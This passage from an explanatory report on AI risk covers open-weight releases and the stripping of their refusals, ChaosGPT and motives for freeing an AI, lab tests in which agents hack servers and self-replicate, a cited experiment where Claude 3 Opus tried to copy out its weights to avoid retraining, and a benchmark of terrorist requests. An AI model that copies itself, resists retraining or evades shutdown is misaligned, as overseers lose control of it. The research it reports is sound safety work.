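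Privacy is another strong reason, because a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patient records in the building instead of trusting an outside service with them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model nearly matched o3, the company's leading closed reasoning model, on a test built from realistic health conversations. It warns that the models do not replace a doctor. Still, a clinic with a poor internet connection and little money could do much more with a downloaded model than with a subscription.

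Open weights also help people the large companies neglect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) mentions speakers of languages with little training text, developers who could never afford to train a model, and security teams that want to search their own systems for weaknesses without relying on a few providers. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.AI is a Chinese company that publishes open models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the benefits are real. A business that builds on a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw the model or raise its price.

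Nobody has a good estimate of how much the benefits of open-weight models are worth. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an econometric estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies cover open-weight AI itself. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk.

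### What OpenAI could no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI can publish a safer version, but it can't make people who already have the model switch.

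OpenAI can't see what people do with their copies of gpt-oss, so a lack of reported misuse is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted service. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as proof that the models were safe.

Classifiers don't stop someone with a private copy, and only one person has to remove the trained refusals. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 open models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that at the frontier the danger comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and alter, but they add that an altered version can spread to many other users. A fraudster or terrorist who downloads one doesn't need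 the skill to make it, and doesn't need much hardware to run a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.

Altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to the studies that Casper and colleagues review. This harm requires neither superhuman ability nor a large organisation.

### OpenAI alters its own model

Before gpt-oss, developers who published weights usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are little help in judging what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who all worked at OpenAI, therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

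They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, the ability to gather specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could not build such a model from scratch, but could train a finished one much further. Most lone attackers have far fewer resources, but this is still a sensible worst case because a lone attacker may later obtain a model that a richer one has trained.

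The team trained the model further in two ways. One rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. The other gave it access to a web browser and aimed to raise its skill in each of the two fields. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

OpenAI assessed the altered gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below this level, so the altered gpt-oss would too if it was no better than o3. The comparison used a version of o3 without refusals for biology, because a determined user might get around the public version's refusals.

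The team also compared gpt-oss with three open models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### The scores

The four main biology tests gave these results:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Lower | About the same as all three |
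| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The long-form questions show why it matters which version of a model a company tests. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it beat the expert baseline. A safety report with only the first score would have described the published model accurately but left out what an attacker could get from it.

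On the other tests, the altered model still fell short of the expert baseline, even after training aimed at finding errors in procedures. This is somewhat reassuring about novices, who would have to work out what went wrong when an experiment failed. The one-point lead over o3 in tacit knowledge means little. The results in OpenAI's model card, which are for the final release version rather than the slightly earlier one in the study, put o3 first on that test as well.

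SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with the company. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The extra training did very little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The main test was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text. On the professional challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model could carry out a complete attack unaided.

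Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but might not hinder someone searching published code for flaws at home.

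OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it published the weights.

### How far the study can be trusted

OpenAI had an interest in the answer, and it asked outsiders to check the method. SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, made a total of 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training data on the subject. It rejected an urgent request to use a stronger set-up around the model in all the tests, saying that partial experiments were unlikely to add much.

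However, nobody outside the company approved the release. METR (2025) said that it had not assessed the model's overall capabilities or the merits of publishing the weights.

The study may also have missed part of what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues say this could be because their specialist data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. The weights will also still be available when people have better training methods and better software to build around a model, so the worst case that OpenAI could produce in the summer of 2025 isn't a permanent upper limit.

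### Marginal risk

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. The first was that the altered model stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold. The second was that release would add little to what attackers could already do, an argument similar to the one OpenAI made for publishing the largest GPT-2. If an attacker can already download Kimi K2, and gpt-oss is only slightly better at biology, then publishing gpt-oss helps him only slightly.

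OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but tested the three rival models mostly as released. The rivals' worst cases were probably worse than their scores suggest, so the comparison probably overstates the gap between them and gpt-oss.

The comparison also depends heavily on when it is made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, another open model, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI added them and found them competitive, which supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell only because other open models had improved, and the next developer could include gpt-oss in its own comparison.

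Small increases in risk therefore add up across companies as well as within one, a weakness of the marginal risk approach that was already apparent with GPT-2. The International AI Safety Report 2026 raises this objection, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level of danger this way.

Suppose the best open model gives an attacker a 1 per cent chance of causing a particular catastrophe. Every developer publishes a new model only if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth compared with the best open model so far. As in the earlier illustration, a million people have access and one in a million would try.

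| Releases so far | An attacker's chance of success | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| 24 | 9.8% | 9.4% |

After 24 releases the attacker is almost ten times as likely to succeed, although every developer kept to the rule. If four companies each published two such models a year, this would take three years. The rule also allows larger increases in risk over time. The first release adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk and the last adds about 0.8, but both count as a 10 per cent increase. The numbers are invented and real progress is less regular, but any rule that compares each release only with the previous one has this defect.

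If the developers instead set a fixed limit, agreeing never to publish a model that gives an attacker more than a 3 per cent chance of success, the first eleven releases would pass and the twelfth would fail.

A single developer is right to consider marginal risk. When an attacker already has an adequate open model, withholding another one protects nobody from that attacker. This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer applies it to everyone else's releases. A fixed limit like OpenAI's High level would help, but that one applies only to OpenAI. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. The least cautious developer therefore decides whether such a model becomes public, much as two students did when they published their copy of GPT-2.

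Marginal risk is also difficult to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people have to agree on a baseline before they can compare results, and often they can't agree on one. The measured risk differs depending on whether the attacker's alternative is assumed to be a free download, a closed model with its refusals bypassed, or a textbook.

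### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer would worry less about altered copies of its model if the safeguards survived alteration, a quality called tamper resistance. One way to seek it is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, on the theory that nobody can train a model to reveal what it never learned.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, carried out with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed material related to biological threats from the training text of some of them. They kept every document that contained no words from a list of suspicious terms. A classifier judged whether the remaining documents were dangerous, so that harmless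 text, such as a notice about covering your mouth when you cough, would not be removed along with laboratory manuals.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats but did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about such threats. This was more than ten times better than earlier defences that developers add after the main training. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents.

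Casper and Kyle O'Brien, who lead the review, also worked on the study, which is a reason for some caution. Developers of such defences have often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other people attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred.

The study also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it hasn't memorised if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. An attacker with a browser and a capable model may therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge. He still has to find the documents he needs, so filtering probably works best for knowledge that is rare or hard to get.

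OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some biological datasets. To see whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biological data. The two did about equally well in biology, which was a disappointing result for the filtering. Wallace and colleagues also drew a hopeful conclusion from it, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biological text to gpt-oss.

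Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering matter, but complain that companies rarely publish how much they removed. They find the evidence most encouraging for whole fields of science or engineering, and weaker for narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as toxicity. Even if filtering worked in cybersecurity, a model that knew nothing about attacks would be bad at defending against them.

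### Twenty-one open models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of how safeguards hold up when a model is altered. A team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They altered each model in nine ways, some hostile and some harmless, and tuned every attack to the model it targeted.

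The team then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, because some alterations ruin a model. One version of Qwen fell from 59 to 18 per cent on this test when the team tried only to make it more harmful. A model that damaged may be of little use even if it complies with every request.

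All 21 models failed, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. For ordinary models of seven or eight billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Even harmless further training weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a company that adapts a model for customer service can make it less safe without meaning to.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Most of the hardening barely changed the worst result. The most successful version lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardening cut its score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. A developer is unlikely to publish a model that has lost so much ability, and users are unlikely to choose it.

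Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none robustly withstood the full set of attacks. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack still produced scores of at least 0.82, whichever settings the team chose for the defence. Such a defence might stop an accidental change or a half-hearted attempt, but Bengio's argument is mainly about a determined attacker.

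*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the University of Waterloo's August 2026 announcement of the results, describes the 21 models as some of the most popular open ones. All were small, with no more than eight billion parameters, and gpt-oss was not among them. In preliminary trials, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to alter, so size alone probably doesn't protect a model. The study tested only refusals and did not examine filtered training data, so it does not refute *Deep Ignorance*.

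A high score means only that the model gave a specific and convincing answer to a harmful request, while OpenAI tested whether the answers would be good enough to help with a weapon. A small model can score 0.9 and still lack the biology knowledge to help with one. The two studies are fairly consistent. The Waterloo results support OpenAI's assumption that refusals on published weights will not last, so what a developer has to judge before release is the model's capability.

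### What a developer can still do before release

Since the safeguards are weak and a release cannot be undone, the recent proposals put most of the work before publication. Zhang wants developers to write down which attacker they have in mind before they run any tests, and suggests describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that is useless to an amateur with a weekend may be very useful to a trained biologist with a year, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which attacker it applies to. For gpt-oss, OpenAI was clear about the attacker's skill and money but said little about how long the attacker could keep trying.

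The limit on acceptable capability should also be lower when the weights are open. Concordia AI and Z.AI reason that a closed service can offer a more capable model because its safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. For example, if a service stops nine in ten attempts at misuse, publishing the same model lets ten times as many through. They want developers to consider who is likely to attack, where people will use the model, and how well society could withstand an attack. A model that helps design a virus is less dangerous in a country that can detect an outbreak early and produce a vaccine quickly.

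A developer could also offer the model as a service first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues think this could help the developer notice unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Outsiders would also have time to study the model, which they lacked with LLaMA. But a trial period mainly shows what people do while the safeguards are on. The developer would still have to alter its own model to learn what happens without them, and Casper and colleagues count both kinds of testing among the field's unsolved technical problems.

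Özcan and colleagues would make a model's openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers could share more capable models under suitable conditions and withhold those that pose a credible threat of misuse. This is reasonable, but demonstrating safety may be difficult. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If so, a strict reading of the proposal could prevent a developer from ever publishing a very capable model, while a loose reading could allow publication whenever the developer's tests failed to find a problem.

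Companies also don't always publish assessments of their models against their own safety frameworks. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without doing so, though Özcan and colleagues note that its framework did not require a public assessment.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that deal with this directly. It exempts most free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation it requires for closed ones, but the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The developer of such a model, open or closed, must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it could cause, report serious incidents, and secure it against theft and intrusion. The duty to prevent theft has little effect once the weights are public.

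A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open model after release. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Gpt-oss-120b probably falls below that threshold. OpenAI says its training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in standard 16-bit arithmetic, so even at full speed the total would be around 7.6 × 10^24. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it may need to, because training computation is only a rough guide to a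 model's abilities. Gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 in several of the biology tests, even though its training was probably below the threshold.

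## ChaosGPT and people who try to set an AI free

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous user posted a YouTube video of ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent. Such a program uses a language model to plan steps and carries them out without a person approving each one. According to The Quint, the user had given it five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

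### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, then a very new open-source project that turned a chatbot's answers into actions. It ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It could browse the internet, read and write files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. The user switched on "continuous mode", in which the agent runs until it meets its goals or somebody stops it.

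Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT then searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. Later it started a second agent, also based on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. That agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and when ChaosGPT failed to persuade it, ChaosGPT went back to Google. At the time of the article, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

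GPT-3.5 could write a plan but could carry out very little of it, and knowing the name of the largest bomb ever built doesn't help anyone get one. A user in *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, added that people shouldn't be scared because the program stops when the laptop is off and had no special ability to get past the passwords that most critical systems require. OpenAI could also have stopped it by closing the account of the person running it.

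ChaosGPT may well have been a stunt. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) describes the creator as a YouTuber who wondered whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity, and Bengio calls the episode a joke "for now". But sincerity matters less here than with other weapons. Someone can joke about building a bomb without building one, but a capable agent given a murderous goal as a joke would still pursue it. The p in the earlier formula, the chance that any one person tries to cause a catastrophe, therefore has to include pranksters, who are probably far more common than people who want everyone dead.

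The video also appeared almost as soon as the tool did, which suggests that the first attempt to misdirect a capable agent may come soon after its release.

### Why someone might free an AI

ChaosGPT was always under human control, because its user and OpenAI could each have shut it down. Someone who seriously wanted to free an AI would try to remove these ways of shutting it down, and people could have very different reasons for doing so.

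One motive for freeing an AI is a wish for destruction. Groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have had that wish, but it is still a hypothesis that someone will sincerely pursue it by releasing an autonomous AI. ChaosGPT is the best-known attempt, and its creator may not have wanted destruction.

Others might believe that the system is conscious, or that its developer is wronging it. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. He reached this conclusion after long conversations with LaMDA while testing whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. In one of these conversations, LaMDA's output described a deep fear of being turned off. Google rejected his claim. Lemoine then went public, published a transcript and found a lawyer to represent the system. The company put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality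 rules and dismissed him that July.

Lemoine used publicity and a lawyer, and there is no sign that he tried to copy LaMDA or get it out of Google. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a more extreme scenario. A laboratory might keep an unsafe AI locked up for testing, with no intention of releasing it, and "hackers, abolitionists, or machine rights fighters" might help it escape, perhaps because they believed that all intelligent beings should be free. Lemoine's case shows that a technically skilled employee can come to hold that belief, but it remains hypothetical that someone would act on it by freeing a system.

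Many more people now have some emotional tie to an AI system. In a survey of 2,028 people for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. When one companion service went down, posts in an online community of its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. Being attached to a chatbot isn't the same as thinking it conscious, and few of these people would break the law for one. But the group is large, so the argument about rare individuals still applies.

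A third belief is that machines should succeed humans. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. He did not urge anyone to steal or release a system, and it is again only a hypothesis that someone who holds this belief might do so.

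Curiosity and the wish to show off are the easiest motives to document, because ChaosGPT's creator put the experiment on YouTube.

The same deterrent won't work on all of these people. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, argues that we should consider prosecuting anyone who encourages AI systems to go rogue. That might well deter a YouTuber, but it would do little to stop someone who expects to die along with everyone else or who thinks the AI is a prisoner he is rescuing.

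A person's motive also affects which model they want. Someone bent on destruction can use any capable model, including an open-weight one. An admirer of LaMDA who wants to free it can't download a substitute, so a developer can stop him by guarding its weights well.

### What a freed system would need

To persist, a freed system would need a model, computers to run it on, money, and some way to copy and maintain itself.

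A developer can stop someone from using a closed model by cutting off their paid account, unless somebody steals the weights, which some employees could do. Access controls can't stop people from using an open-weight model.

Computing power is harder to withhold, because some capable models need little of it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single data-centre chip. Renting that chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. A cloud company can check who its customers are and shut down a server, but it has no control over a machine at home, and a model of this size fits on the best consumer graphics cards. The largest models need much more hardware, which is harder to obtain and hide.

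A freed system could also steal computing power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The virus uses an open-weight model to break into computers, then runs the model on the infected machines' graphics processors. Good security on the target machines helps prevent this, but identity checks at a cloud company do not.

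Banks and payment companies can refuse to open an account or freeze one, so access controls can make money harder to get. But the sums above are small enough for one person to pay out of a salary. An AI system might also earn or steal money. Krueger mentions a Chinese agent that reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody has properly explained why.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the weights file could copy it and start a new instance. A developer can keep the file out of the agent's reach. Once the file is public, only other people can limit access, by keeping their own machines patched and password-protected. A system that runs for months also has to survive crashes, closed accounts and people who want to shut it down. Rules about who may use the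 model don't affect whether it has the skill to do that.

A human helper makes all of this easier because he can pass the identity check, pay the bill and restart the program when it crashes. But the system then depends on him, and the police can arrest him and seize his computers. A system that can spread to other people's machines by itself doesn't need him, so the most important skill here is self-replication, the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on other computers.

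### Tests of self-replication

UK AISI measures this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that includes passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute judged that these models were still unlikely to replicate in the real world. They did best at early stages such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The tests took place in controlled settings, with simulated versions of some outside services, and examined each skill separately. When it introduced RepliBench, the institute explained that a model that fails the tests probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still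 fail at the complete task. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

It also found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. This is reassuring about an AI escaping on its own, but less so about a person trying to free one, because that person can tell it to replicate.

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They instructed an agent to break into a server they had deliberately made vulnerable, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy running. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so these models installed a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

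| Model | Weights | Runs in which it refused | Working copy, when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 0% | 13% |
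| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 19% | 33% |

Most of these rates come from 30 to 50 runs each, so Qwen3.5-122B's apparent lead over Claude Opus 4 could be chance. The rise from 6 per cent for Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance.

The team also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

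Whether such a system would spread outside the laboratory depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If the average is below one, the population dies out. In the laboratory, a copy of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in as few as 6 per cent of attempts, and a successful replication took up to an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Even with a 6 per cent success rate, a copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would produce about 14 others, enough for rapid growth.

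That calculation assumes a fresh, badly defended server with a powerful graphics processor for every attempt. If only one machine in a hundred were suitable and the agent still spent an hour on each, the average would fall to 0.14 and the population would die out. A faster search for suitable machines would raise the average again. Air and colleagues did not test this search, because they gave the agent its target, but they think it is probably the main obstacle in practice. Palisade's public simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets, reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit.

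Detection could also take much less than 10 days. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable. This objection is weaker for small models, which have smaller files.

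In October 2026, Anthropic reported tests of whether small models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some of the security. Anthropic expects small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though it thinks they would spread slowly. These results suggest that UK AISI's 2025 judgement of what models can do is out of date, but they don't document a freed system surviving in the real world.

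Leading developers have meanwhile relaxed their rules on this ability. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes a model's release depend on whether it can replicate autonomously, and that in 2026 Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the list of capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards.

### Would an aligned system refuse?

Better alignment could reduce this risk. A system that reliably acted as a responsible developer intended would refuse to pursue ChaosGPT's goals. It would also decline an offer of freedom, because its developer would forbid it from running outside anyone's control.

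Refusals sometimes work. The second agent in the ChaosGPT video refused to help, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time in Palisade's tests. But ChaosGPT, which apparently ran the same model as the agent that refused, kept planning. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs and made a working copy in 7 per cent of all runs. If attempts are independent, someone with a private copy who tried ten times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

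Safeguards on closed models can improve a great deal. UK AISI found that, for some kinds of dangerous request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested, and almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so developers can't expect refusals to become reliable just because models become more capable.

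A person who holds the weights can change the system's values. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI built to cure cancer. If someone reverses a single sign in the formula that scores its success, it tries to cause as many cases as possible. A language model's values don't depend on one sign, but further training can remove its refusals, as the experiments on gpt-oss and other open models showed. Training can also lead a model to try to escape. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

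This reply seems decisive in the case of someone who wants destruction and has the weights of a capable model. Good security on the machines he would attack can still help.

It is less decisive against someone like Lemoine. A person who believes an AI system has a mind of its own has a strong reason not to retrain it, because retraining would change the mind he wants to rescue. If the system told him it preferred to stay under human oversight, he might leave it there, or he might decide that its developer had trained it to say so.

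## Extremists and lone attackers who use AI models

A person who has decided to kill doesn't need to free an AI if an ordinary chatbot will help him. Researchers have measured how often chatbots agree to requests for this kind of help, but they know much less about whether the help makes an attacker more dangerous.

### A benchmark for terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presents the first benchmark designed specifically to test how AI models respond to requests from terrorists. The organisation, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, paid for the benchmark itself. In the pilot run, published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models.

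Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed. They ranged from 7-billion-parameter models to the flagships of large companies, and included Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Two of the open models were versions that other people had altered to remove refusals, and the team compared them with the originals.

The team listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them, including requests about weapons, attack planning and avoiding detection. Every test was a single question in English, and the tester never argued with a refusal or tried again. The team asked for the same thing with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose and with an innocent one.

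The team graded each answer by comparing it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time, and called any help beyond that "uplift". For the most dangerous weapons, the team also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help an attacker.

About a third of the answers gave uplift. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. Another 15 per cent of answers began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so anyone who judged them by their first sentence would have counted them as safe. If the outright refusals gave no help, roughly one answer in ten neither refused nor gave uplift. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of danger, because it can understate or overstate it.

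Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave answers that the team considered accurate and detailed enough to act on. Some news coverage misreported this result as a third of chatbots.

The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about matters such as operational security (hiding one's plans from investigators). Developers seem to have trained their models mainly to refuse the kinds of requests they expected.

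Models also complied more often when the user gave an innocent purpose (42 per cent) than when the user declared a harmful one (17 per cent), although the technical content was the same. A chatbot usually can't check whether the stated purpose is true, which is one argument for the identity checks that some developers now require for risky uses.

### Closed, open and altered models

Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so a model's original developer could make it fairly cautious whether or not the weights were public. The Chinese company MiniMax's model came close behind. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. The altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, in line with the University of Waterloo's results.

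The benchmark is less reliable for comparing individual models. If the team divided the answers evenly, each model gave about 90, so its refusal rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that ChatGPT refused 48 per cent of the requests, a figure raised at a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. That is nine points below the average for all the models, but the difference could be due to chance.

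Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because real users can persist after a refusal. A later test by the US Government Accountability Office supports this. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all held back at first but eventually helped to plan attacks. OpenAI says the investigators used an older version of ChatGPT.

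The benchmark also leaves out some obstacles to an attacker. A person who keeps asking a closed model about bombs may lose his account, but a test of single questions can't measure how often that happens. An altered model that complies every time may still give bad answers. The benchmark graded text, so it can't show how many people would manage to use that text to carry out an attack.

### Two bombings

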